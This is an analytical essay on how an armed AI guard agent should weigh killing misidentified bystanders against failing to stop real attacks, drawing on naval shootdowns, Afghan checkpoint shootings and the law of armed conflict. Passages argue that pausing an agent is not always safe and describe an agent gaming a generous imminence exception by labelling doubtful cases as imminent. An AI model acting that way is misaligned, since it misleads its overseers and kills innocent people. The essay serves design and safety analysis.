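# How an AI agent should act when defending someone may mean harming a misidentified bystander

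## The choice an agent faces and the terms used to describe it

An AI agent that guards people or computers will sometimes have to decide whether to use force against someone who looks like an attacker before it can confirm that the person is one. Waiting may let a real attacker kill the people or steal or destroy the data that the agent protects, but acting may kill or ruin an innocent person. Soldiers, police officers and bodyguards have long faced this choice, and they decide much of it on the spot. An AI agent's designers have to decide beforehand how it should choose, because it will apply whatever rule they wrote or trained into it.

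For example, an armed AI agent is guarding a convoy of four people when a car carrying two people speeds towards them. One in 100 such approaches is an attack (this share is called the base rate). An attack that the agent doesn't stop kills all four people in the convoy. Firing stops the car and kills both people inside. Leaving warnings aside for now, the agent can fire or hold back, and the car may or may not be attacking, so there are four possible outcomes.

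| | The car is attacking (1 in 100) | The car is harmless (99 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent fires** | The two people in the car die and the four live | The two people in the car die for nothing: a mistaken attack |
| **The agent holds back** | The four die: a missed attack | Nobody dies |

The numbers are invented, but the situation is familiar. Oppel reported in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (2010) that American and NATO troops in Afghanistan, firing from convoys and checkpoints, killed at least 30 people in 95 shootings between June 2009 and March 2010, and that none of the victims proved to be a danger. These figures do not provide a base rate because they include only the people troops shot, not the cars they let through or the attacks they failed to stop.

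A blanket rule does badly whether it requires firing or forbids it. Over 100 approaches, an agent that always fires saves four people and kills the 198 people in the 99 harmless cars. If the agent never fires, the four die. Never firing results in far fewer innocent deaths, but an agent that never fires doesn't need a weapon. The case for arming the guard depends on its ability to tell at least some harmless cars from attacking ones, and on an action threshold. This threshold is the probability of a real attack above which the rule permits force.

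### Two errors that nobody can undo

A mistaken attack, or false positive, is the use of force against someone harmless. A missed attack, or false negative, is the failure to use force against a real attacker. Only better evidence can reduce both errors. With the same sensors, a designer can reduce one only by increasing the other. For example, an agent that fires on weaker evidence will miss fewer attackers but kill more harmless people.

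Neither error can be undone. This is obvious when the agent mistakenly shoots the people in the car, but easy to overlook when it fails to protect the people in the convoy, because holding fire keeps options open at first. While the car is 300 metres away, the agent can still decide to shoot. Once the car is too close for force to save anyone, having held fire is as final as having shot.

Most AI systems do work where stopping is safe. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's AI model Claude should behave, says Claude should accept a pause when Anthropic asks for one, partly because this "null action" is rarely harmful. That is plausible for an assistant that drafts letters or writes code. But if the convoy's guard takes the null action, four people die in one of every 100 approaches, and nobody knows in advance which one. People can still keep the power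 to switch such an agent off, but it is safe to use only before the convoy sets out or after someone else has taken over the guarding.

### Who is who

The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and protects. In the example, this is the four people in the convoy. Anthropic uses the word for everyone Claude acts for, including Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. In guard work, the firm that gives the orders and the people in the vehicles may be different parties with different interests, but the convoy example leaves out that complication.

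The two people in the car are not principals, but that does not mean their wellbeing is unimportant. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people it does not work for. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Consideration is too inexact a guide for an armed guard, who needs a figure for how much worse it is to kill one innocent person than to fail to save one of the four.

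The people in the car are apparent attackers until the agent knows more, because the evidence suggests that they are hostile but does not settle whether they are. If they threaten no one, they are misidentified bystanders. An agent that shoots them hits its intended target but is wrong to believe that they are a threat. This differs from killing someone who is near the intended target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes such a case from July 2026, when a Russian drone steered by experimental AI killed three Ukrainian civilians. Its operators had programmed it to destroy fuel tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Nothing in the account suggests that the drone classified them as a threat.

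The difference matters because remedies for one kind of harm don't prevent the other. A smaller warhead, or a wider camera view just before firing, can spare people who happen to stand near a target. Neither protects two people whom the agent mistakes for the target. The American military learned this slowly in Afghanistan, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report by CNA, a research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents. Commanders assumed that civilians were dying beside valid targets, and their efforts to reduce the deaths between 2006 and 2008 did not work. Analysts who reviewed the incidents found that about half were misidentifications. CNA divides these into misperceptions, in which troops take civilians for a threat because of how they look or behave, and misassociations, in which troops attach sound information about a real enemy to the wrong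 people. The speeding car is a case of misperception, though a false tip about a white saloon could turn it into a misassociation.

Estimates of how common the error is vary with the kind of operation and who does the counting. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) gives much lower shares than CNA's one half for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Misidentification played a part in 4 percent of the cases that the military judged credible, and was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents at sites that New York Times reporters visited. The gap between those two figures is a reason to distrust military files as a measure of this error. Both figures are probably lower than CNA's partly because many airstrikes follow a period of surveillance, whereas troops on a road judge a stranger on a few seconds of driving. CNA found that civilians at checkpoints were harmed mainly because their behaviour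 was misread, and the convoy's situation is much closer to a checkpoint than to an airstrike.

It also matters whom the force protects. In the basic example, the agent defends its principal. If the car were heading for a crowd at a bus stop, the agent would be defending third parties, and somebody would have to decide whether its job includes protecting them. If the car were about to hit an empty robotic escort vehicle, the agent would be defending only itself.

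For that last case, Leys argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that during tense periods between states not yet at war, swarms of autonomous weapons should take the first hit before firing back, unless human life is at risk. If drones patrolling a disputed border detect a missile battery's radar locking on to them, and calculate that they will lose 5 to 10 percent of their number, they may dodge but may not fire until the missile has detonated. Leys wants to lower the risk that a crisis escalates or that a state breaks international law, and a state whose drones must take a real loss before they shoot back is less likely to fire the first shot by mistake. The loss also removes doubt about whether an attack took place. The exception for human life rests on the view that robots are worth less than people.

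The proposal is persuasive for a swarm that can lose a few members. It is harder to apply when the machine is the principal's only protection, since an attack on the escort vehicle may be the start of an attack on the four people behind it. Leys's exception for human life would permit force in that case. But a careless designer could use the exception to justify treating every threat to the machine as a threat to a person, so the rule needs a threshold for how direct the danger to people must be.

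### Known odds and ambiguity

In the convoy example, the agent has the advantage of knowing the base rate. It is like someone drawing from an urn known to hold one red ball and 99 white ones, who can't be sure of the next draw but knows the odds. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, or known only as a range, as when the urn holds 100 balls but nobody has counted the red ones.

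Real guards are mostly in the position of someone drawing from the second urn, because they don't know the odds. The share of approaches on this road that are attacks might be one in 1,000 or one in 20, since an insurgent group may have moved into the district last week. Over 1,000 approaches, those rates mean one attack or 50, and a rule that suits one rate may be indefensible at the other. The sensors' reliability is also uncertain, because their makers measured it somewhere else.

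Ambiguity is easy to confuse with doubt. An agent with well-founded odds of one half is very unsure but faces no ambiguity, and an agent can also feel nearly certain on evidence whose reliability nobody has established. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls such misplaced confidence from a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all led the platoon leader to the same conclusion, and the platoon fired on the wrong location. Several reports that agree are worth much less than they seem if they share a cause, such as smoke, exhaustion or an expectation everyone on the ridge already holds.

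### What changes when the defender is a machine

A machine has no life to lose. Rules for human troops have to leave room for the fact that the person with the rifle may die, and when General Stanley McChrystal tightened the rules in Afghanistan to spare civilians, he also told troops that nothing had changed to limit their right to defend themselves, as Oppel reports. A designer can ask a robot to run risks that no commander could fairly ask of a private. In the convoy this gains less than one might hope, because the four people are still mortal. It removes the guard's own survival from the calculation and leaves theirs. (Whether it also changes what the guard may morally do is a question about the weight of a stranger's life.)

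A machine also acts faster than people can review its actions. Sometimes that speed is the reason for using one. Leys gives the example of a warship attacked by more missiles than a sailor could shoot down, where a computer controlling the defences may save the crew. But the same speed can reduce human review to a formality or eliminate it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics of military AI warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). When harm is irreversible, a later review can only assign blame and improve the next decision.

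However, whether a fast agent shoots sooner or looks longer depends on its design. An agent that can decide in a hundredth of a second can watch the car during the seconds a human would have needed to decide. CNA suggests that AI could perform part of what soldiers call tactical patience by pausing an engagement whenever certain risk factors are present.

The third difference, which most changes how to think about the rule, is that a single rule runs in many copies. Suppose the guard misreads only one harmless car in 1,000. A crew could travel with it for years and think it flawless. Across a fleet that meets 10,000 approaches, the same rule kills about twenty harmless people. They will tend to be alike, because whatever confuses one copy (a roof rack, say, or a driver who cannot see the warning light) confuses every other. An opponent who finds such a flaw can also use it everywhere, which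 is one reason Leys wants each weapon to transmit its data before it fires.

A rule copied across many vehicles can be corrected faster than the habits of a human force. McChrystal's directives coincided with a fall of more than a third in deaths from aerial attacks in 2009, but civilian deaths from convoy and checkpoint shootings hardly declined, from 41 the year before to 36. Thousands of frightened people at roadblocks do not all change their habits at once. An engineer can correct a shared rule in every vehicle overnight, provided the agent follows the new rule, which somebody has to check in a trained system. Setting the rule is therefore closer to making a policy than to making a decision about one car, and the person who sets it should expect both kinds of error and know roughly how many will occur.

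### Where the choice arises, and the order of the steps

Air-defence systems such as the American Patriot must distinguish incoming missiles from friendly or civilian aircraft, sometimes within seconds. Armed drones have begun to pick out people without human help. Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts that a swarm of ten killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years ago. A guard robot at a factory may find someone climbing the fence at night who could be a burglar or a worker who has lost a pass. A program that defends a hospital's network may detect a login from an unfamiliar country and have to decide whether to block it, when the user could be an intruder or a doctor on holiday who urgently needs a patient's records.

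Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing or planting a bomb. The convoy is on the ground, the harder setting. However, Ramos's own case is one of human error, made with every advantage a leader could ask for. It is good evidence that situations on the ground are hard for anyone to judge, but it doesn't show whether humans or autonomous weapons would make fewer errors there.

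Someone setting the guard's rule can start with the record of past mistakes to learn which signs mislead defenders. Law and rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when and how its troops may use force) then exclude some options regardless of the arithmetic. For the remaining options, the arithmetic gives an action threshold, which depends on how much weight the rule gives a stranger's life. The next step is to consider the alternatives to deciding at once (waiting, warning or asking a human) and the likelihood that attackers will study the rule and adapt to it. The same steps apply to an agent that defends a computer network, where some of the harm is reversible. The designer still has to write the priorities down, train the agent to follow them, and test whether it does.

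## How past defenders mistook harmless people for attackers

The best records of mistaken attacks come from warships and air-defence batteries, which log what their sensors detect. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can compare what the crew believed with what its instruments recorded. Investigators of checkpoint shootings usually have little evidence besides the soldiers' own accounts.

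| Incident | What the defender believed | What was there | Time to decide | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | A passing Iraqi jet | A jet about to fire two missiles | The jet was on screen from 200 miles out | 37 American sailors |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An Iranian fighter descending to attack | An airliner, climbing | Under five minutes | 290 civilians |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Incoming missiles | A British jet and a US Navy jet | About a minute in the British case | 3 allied airmen |
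| Flight 752, 2020 | A missile heading for Tehran | An airliner leaving Tehran | Under a minute | 176 civilians |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Anti-ship missiles | Jets from the carrier it was guarding | Unknown | None |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Three American fighters | Unknown | None |

The 466 people on the two airliners were civilians. The aircrew in the 2003, 2024 and 2026 cases were on the same side as the people who fired at them. Defenders shot down their aircraft even though friendly aircraft carry identification equipment, which a family in a speeding car doesn't have. Like the Afghan checkpoint figures, this list leaves out everyone defenders rightly let pass, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

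### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly fired two missiles at jets returning to the aircraft carrier it was protecting, the USS Harry S. Truman. The ships faced a real threat in the Red Sea that night. The Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen, had tried to hit Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, according to an Air Force Times report on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025. The carrier's jets had just bombed Houthi targets, and the Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected. An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the ships shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the mistake.

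Two systems should have shown the crew that the jets were American. Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends an aircraft a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. Ships and aircraft share their positions over Link 16, a data network. It had been cutting out for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports crew testimony that the IFF display sometimes showed stale replies or failed to match them with the rest of the radar picture.

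The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch changed while the jets were flying back, and nobody told the new operators that the IFF was faulty. The crew also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. On the cruiser's screens, the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

If the crew believed that every friendly aircraft was back on deck, they could easily have decided to fire a missile, because an unknown contact flying towards the carrier during an attack would probably be hostile. With a faulty IFF set, the lack of a reply was hardly evidence of this, but it would have seemed to confirm it to a crew who expected any American jet to answer. Other sensors were little help because the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed on its deck, and the radar plane overhead had faults of its own.

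The first jet was a tanker. Its crew of two saw the missile launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them, just before it hit. About a minute later, the crew of a second jet watched another missile pass one or two plane lengths behind them and explode in the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

At the time of the first shot, the carrier group's legal officer saw that a contact the crew had identified as a cruise missile was marked as a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Both missiles had left the ship within the first minute or so. An order could hardly have saved the tanker, but one given within seconds might have prevented the second shot. TWZ reported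 that the people who needed to act on calls to cease fire ignored or did not hear them.

Investigators held the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but they also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasizes a lack of joint training and of what the Navy calls forceful backup, in which subordinates challenge a doubtful decision. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to the Gettysburg, so a new captain would have faced the same fault. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting the combat system that its warships share.

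### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

During the Iran-Iraq War, American warships were in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping. In 1987 the US Navy failed to recognize an attacker there, and less than fourteen months later, in 1988, it mistook harmless people for attackers.

The first error was to hold fire. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark from about 12 miles away, killing 37 sailors. Navybook's *USS Stark, On Fire* reports that an operator had noted the jet when it was 200 miles away, and an account from the U.S. Naval Institute adds that an American radar plane warned the ship of its approach. A lookout apparently gave the first warning of the missiles, seconds before they hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the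 Stark never fired in its own defence, and that the Navy reprimanded its captain and weapons officer, who both left the service.

The Iraqi pilot had made a mistake too. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the pilot believed the ship was inside a war zone where Iraq treated any vessel as hostile, but that American tracking data put it 10 to 15 nautical miles outside. Iraq apologised. The ship's crew had failed to recognise a real attack, even though the pilot made it in error. An agent that looked only for malice would also have let this jet through, because it would have overlooked that someone who fires by mistake can still kill.

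After the attack on the USS Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them. Those rules were in force on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. During the fight, Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian airliners shared with the Iranian military. Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. His ship shot down the airliner seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

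The crew had reasons to be suspicious. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to that airfield, and the crew had intelligence reports of a possible attack around the Fourth of July. The airliner took off 27 minutes behind schedule and flew towards the ship, and its pilots did not answer repeated warnings.

*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) describes how suspicion became a definite identification. The crew first listed the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up an IFF code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. Flight 655 was not sending that code. The operator had aimed the query at the Bandar Abbas area, and its range did not follow a moving aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand, so the reply may well have come from another plane near the airfield. One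 officer suggested the contact was a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

Less than half a minute before the decision to fire, another crew member reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, as an attacker might. It was in fact climbing and had passed 13,000 feet, and the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its flight accurately. Three others in the room supported the false report. Investigators could not establish whether they had done so independently, and Ramos's agreeing reports raised the same difficulty in Afghanistan. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account, reports that the crew of the nearby USS Sides, which was under Rogers's tactical command, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

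Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended Rogers in an endorsement attached to the report. Crowe argued that none of the errors was critical. An attacker could have sent a civilian code or none, and might well have flown in an airliner's corridor. Even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until he received proof otherwise, which he never did.

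This is a fair judgment on a captain with gunboats around the ship and a few minutes to think, but it would be a dangerous rule for a machine. Once the crew had assumed hostility, almost nothing an ordinary airliner does could count as evidence that it was harmless, because an attacker could imitate all of it. Only an answer to the radio warnings might have helped, and the airliner's crew was not monitoring the emergency frequency.

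The Pentagon's first public account repeated what the crew had believed. Crowe told reporters that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Fogarty's report contradicted all three claims. Early official statements about more recent shootdowns therefore deserve some caution.

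The Stark only partly explains the Vincennes, because the revised rules do not explain why the crew misread the altitude. However, a Navy officer in 1988 could see that waiting had ended two careers, and after the Vincennes the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew. An institution that punishes people for failing to stop real attacks, but excuses them for attacking harmless people by mistake, will get more mistaken attacks, whatever its written rules require. An AI agent trained with the same penalties would also make more mistaken attacks.

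### Shootdowns in 2003, 2020 and 2026

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down a British jet and a US Navy fighter in separate incidents, killing two British airmen and an American pilot (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). In the British case, a computer classified the returning jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. British investigators later found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system did not respond, and the soldiers had about a minute to accept or reject the classification. The final decision was theirs, but they had little information of their own that could justify overruling the computer.

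On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International flight 752 as it climbed away from Tehran, killing all 176 civilians aboard. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. According to Iran's accident report, the crew had not realigned their equipment after the unit moved. It was off by more than 100 degrees, so the departing airliner seemed to be flying towards the city. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without permission. This account comes from the state that fired, and Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, called the report incomplete.

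The Kuwaiti case is the least understood. On the second day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the region. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation, and no official findings had appeared by early December 2026.

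Unofficial accounts explain it differently. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by TWZ, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. A drone had hit a base and killed six Americans. In June, Binnie (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026* that nobody had corroborated the single-fighter report. Three Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their own low-level raid had caused the confusion, but they had an obvious reason to take credit.

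Video suggests that the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to see the American jets, but that would not rule out an honest mistake. In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after a visual check, killing 26 people. However, a former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick (*Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, 2026) that an accidental launch could explain one loss but not three. Newdick thinks it possible, though hard to believe, that the Kuwaiti pilot attacked on purpose. Without the findings, nobody can say whether better identification would have saved the jets.

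Another case followed on 4 December 2026, when an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot ejected and survived, and the investigation is still under way, according to The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026). Two days later the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term describes the error more exactly, but the Pentagon applies it only when friendly units fire on American or allied forces, so it would not cover the passengers of flight 655.

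### Misread behaviour in Afghanistan

Most of these crews judged a mark on a screen, but soldiers in Afghanistan could often see the person in front of them and still made the same mistake many times. They usually had to decide whether someone showed hostile intent, which is roughly a threat of imminent force inferred from behaviour. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and other observers to examine how American, British, French and German forces made that judgment.

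Many of the signs that defenders relied on were part of ordinary life. Insurgents dug, ran and carried jerry cans, but so did a great many farmers. Troops shot people digging irrigation ditches because they thought the diggers were burying bombs. During night raids, they shot people who ran from their own homes, treating the running as a tactical manoeuvre. An American commander recalled that troops had used deadly force against a speeding car and then learned that it was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. In Helmand province, American soldiers shot a man who had no weapon or bomb-making materials as he crossed a river with a yellow jerry can, a container that people often used for water and insurgents sometimes used for bombs.

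Several studies that Gaston cites suggest that such cases were common:

- The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned found that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan happened in self-defence situations.
- A US Defense Department study found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were one of the leading causes of civilian casualties.
- Human Rights Watch found that the airstrikes with the most civilian casualties were those that commanders justified by an immediate threat to troops.

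Only the Defense Department's finding is directly about misidentification, because the people who died in self-defence situations or airstrikes include some who happened to be near a real attacker. But the finding is consistent with CNA's figure of about half. An investigator also told Gaston that the way American troops in particular used self-defence and hostile intent was "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012.

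The commander who described the speeding car added that the soldier had followed the rules of engagement and the Afghans had done nothing wrong. Someone who judged an AI guard only by whether it obeyed its rule would miss every death of that kind. Gaston found that forces got better at reading behaviour as the war went on, which curbed some of the worst misreadings, but civilians kept dying in such situations, most prominently at the hands of American troops.

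### Four recurring causes and their warning signs

Four causes recur in these cases, and there was some sign of each before anyone fired, though the signs are clearer in hindsight. A faulty IFF set means that the crew should trust its conclusions less, but not that a mistake is about to happen. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks without anyone shooting at a friendly jet.

**A recent attack makes defenders too quick to see another.** The Gettysburg, the Vincennes and the Iranian unit near Tehran all fired during an attack or while expecting one. A recent attack is a good reason to think another is more likely, but it is a warning sign when a crew starts to explain every new contact as part of the same attack. Crowe wrote that flight 655 "logically appeared" to be connected with the gunboats, but they were connected mostly by timing. A crew can check itself by asking what it would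 have made of the same contact on a quiet day, and whether the difference comes from anything the contact has done.

**The crew assumes that its identification equipment works.** On the Gettysburg, the outgoing watch did not tell the next watch about the equipment's recorded outages. Near Tehran, by Iran's account, a unit had moved without realigning its equipment. Crews can test for such faults by querying an aircraft they already know to be friendly. If it does not answer, an unknown aircraft's failure to answer is very weak evidence that it is hostile. An AI guard could run such a test every few minutes and pass the result to whoever takes over. Warnings also need testing, since a driver who does not respond to a warning light may not have seen it.

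**Nobody rechecks an early label.** The crew of the Gettysburg came to treat an "unknown" contact as a missile, and the crew of the Vincennes came to treat an "assumed hostile" contact as an F-14. The warning sign on the Vincennes was that newer data conflicted with the label, since the supposed attacker was climbing while the crew spoke of a descent. A subtler sign is that nobody can name an observation that would remove the label. An agent can guard against both problems by storing the evidence for each label and rechecking it whenever new data arrive, especially just before firing. It also has to record where each report came from, or it may count one faulty reading several times.

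**Nobody can halt the action.** This problem can be visible before a mission starts, if no one can say who may stop a shot, what that person will see and how long an order takes to arrive. In the Gettysburg's carrier group, a lawyer spotted the friendly marking, but the watch captain gave no order for almost five minutes. The operator near Tehran could not reach the command centre and fired anyway. A halt can work when troops have to ask before firing. After the shooting in Helmand, according to a journalist who was there, soldiers asked for permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, and their superiors refused. A rehearsal with a harmless car would show whether a human can stop the convoy's guard from firing in the few seconds available.

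## Learn what law and rules of engagement already require

Soldiers who fire at a speeding car usually justify it as self-defence. Gaston points out that the law of armed conflict contains no rule on a soldier's self-defence. The details therefore come from rules of engagement and each country's domestic law.

Which law applies to the convoy's guard depends on who runs the convoy. If an army at war runs it, the law of armed conflict covers every shot. If an aid agency or a security firm runs it, the guard has roughly the rights of any armed civilian, and ordinary criminal law determines whether a killing was a crime. Either way, no court can punish the agent. A court would look at the people who built it, approved it and sent it out, so they need to know what the law would have required of a human guard.

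### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Rules of engagement let troops respond to hostile acts and hostile intent. The American rules define a hostile act as attacking US forces, attacking people or property they have orders to protect, or directly impeding their mission. Hostile intent is a threat to do any of these things. European armies use the same terms but define them differently, and a British soldier told Gaston that the distinctions were "murky" at best.

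All four countries in Gaston's study attach similar conditions to self-defence. The threat must be imminent, force must be necessary to stop it, and the response must be proportionate. Killing the people in the car is unnecessary if a flare would make the driver stop, or if the convoy could turn off the road. Proportionality limits the amount of force, so a guard that can stop the car by hitting its engine should not fire a missile at it.

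The countries differ most over imminence. The United States does not require an imminent threat to be immediate. A senior German commander gave Gaston the example of a man building a bomb in a place so remote that the bomb could not reach any troops for several days. The commander said Americans would treat the bomb-maker as a lawful target but Germans would not.

When there is time, troops try weaker measures before they shoot to kill. American soldiers learned the sequence as "shout, show, shove, shoot": call out, show the weapon, block or restrain the person, fire a warning shot, then aim at the person. With a car, they used signs, lights and flares, then shots into the road, then shots at the engine. The American rules call for a warning only when time and circumstances permit, so the driver of a car that comes round a bend 40 metres away may get no warning.

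Military training material describes almost exactly the convoy's problem. One American example reads, "A vehicle purposefully speeding directly at you is a hostile act." European guidance describes a speeding vehicle whose driver does not respond to warning signs. Even then, most European troops would need separate authority to fire, because their countries do not count a hostile act of this kind as grounds for self-defence.

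The American example uses the word "purposefully", but purpose is what the soldier has to determine. A camera can measure speed and direction, but a designer who copied the example into software would still have to decide what counts as evidence of purpose. The European example is easier to program because an agent can at least record that it gave a warning and that the car kept coming.

### What broad and narrow readings cost

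Gaston asked interviewees how they would have handled the same situations in Afghanistan. Two of the answers show how much the armies differed.

| | Where the right of self-defence comes from | Could troops fire first? | Could they shoot a man who had just fired and then dropped his weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | The state's right to defend itself | Yes, if they perceived a threat | Yes |
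| **Britain** | Domestic criminal law | Generally yes before July 2007, generally no afterwards | Doubtful before July 2007, no afterwards |
| **France** | Domestic criminal law | Most said no | No, unless he was moving to attack again |
| **Germany** | Domestic criminal law | No before mid-2009, yes afterwards | No before mid-2009; afterwards about half said yes |

Britain tightened its rules of engagement in Afghanistan after heavy fighting in Helmand had killed many civilians. It put its troops on a set of peacekeeping rules called Card Alpha, which it relaxed only briefly in 2009. Germany, which had maintained that it was not fighting a war in Afghanistan, loosened its rules as the north of the country became more dangerous.

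A broad reading lets troops act early on weak signs. One platoon commander ordered an anti-tank missile fired at four women collecting grass on a hilltop after mistaking their sickles for weapons. In Iraq in 2007, an American helicopter crew mistook camera equipment for rifles and a grenade launcher, and killed two Reuters cameramen and ten other civilians. Broad readings also seemed to go with heavier responses. After a vehicle bomb hit their convoy near Jalalabad in 2007, US Marines fired at the cars and fields around them, although the bombing was no evidence against the people in the other cars. They killed 19 civilians and wounded 50.

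A narrow reading of self-defence puts troops and the people they are supposed to protect at risk. Taliban fighters learned that many NATO soldiers were not allowed to shoot an unarmed man, so they fired and then dropped their weapons. A German soldier watched armed fighters getting into position to shoot but could not get permission to fire, because the fighters did not yet endanger anyone. In Kosovo, French troops did not use force against a violent and partly armed mob because French self-defence law required them to identify an individual attacker, and they could not.

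Narrow rules did not end mistaken attacks either. In 2013, well into the restricted period, British troops called in a helicopter strike on a man carrying watermelons home from the bazaar because they believed he was planting a bomb.

The worst case under narrow rules was an airstrike called in from a German base at Kunduz in September 2009. Insurgents had hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck in mud. NATO had restricted airstrikes to protect civilians, and a commander who served there soon afterwards told Gaston that the colonel in charge could get one only by declaring that troops were in contact with the enemy, which amounts to a claim of self-defence. The colonel did so, and the strike killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians who had come to collect fuel.

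An agent trained to protect its convoy, and given strict limits with a generous exception for imminent threats, would have a reason to classify doubtful cases as imminent, much as the colonel did. The exception should therefore apply only when something other than the agent's own classification, such as a measured distance and closing speed, confirms that the threat is imminent.

The interviews do not show how many lives either reading saved or how many deaths it caused. American troops often fought in more dangerous areas than their allies and served 12 to 18 months at a time, against four to six for many Europeans, and soldiers from several countries thought exhaustion and grief made people quicker to shoot. The British change is better evidence because the same army can be compared before and after it in the same province. Gaston's interviewees thought the tighter rules reduced civilian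 harm somewhat, while some soldiers said they could no longer protect themselves properly. But Britain also changed its strategy in those years, so any change in civilian harm or soldiers' safety cannot be attributed to the rules alone.

Some of the Europeans' restraint came from a fear of prosecution. Until 2005, a French soldier who fired in response to hostile intent, even under orders, risked a criminal charge at home. An agent does not fear prosecution, so its designers have to write the restraint into the rule.

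### How much doubt forbids an attack

In war, an army acting in self-defence must still follow the general rules on whom it may attack. The most important of these for the convoy are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty whose parties include Britain, France and Germany. The United States is not a party, but it accepts some of the same rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty.

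Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker must presume, in case of doubt, that objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools, are not being used for military action. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and to give an effective warning if circumstances permit and the attack may affect civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

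A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A suicide bomber at the wheel is therefore a lawful target even without a uniform. The guard has to work out whether the driver is attacking, but not whether the driver belongs to an armed group.

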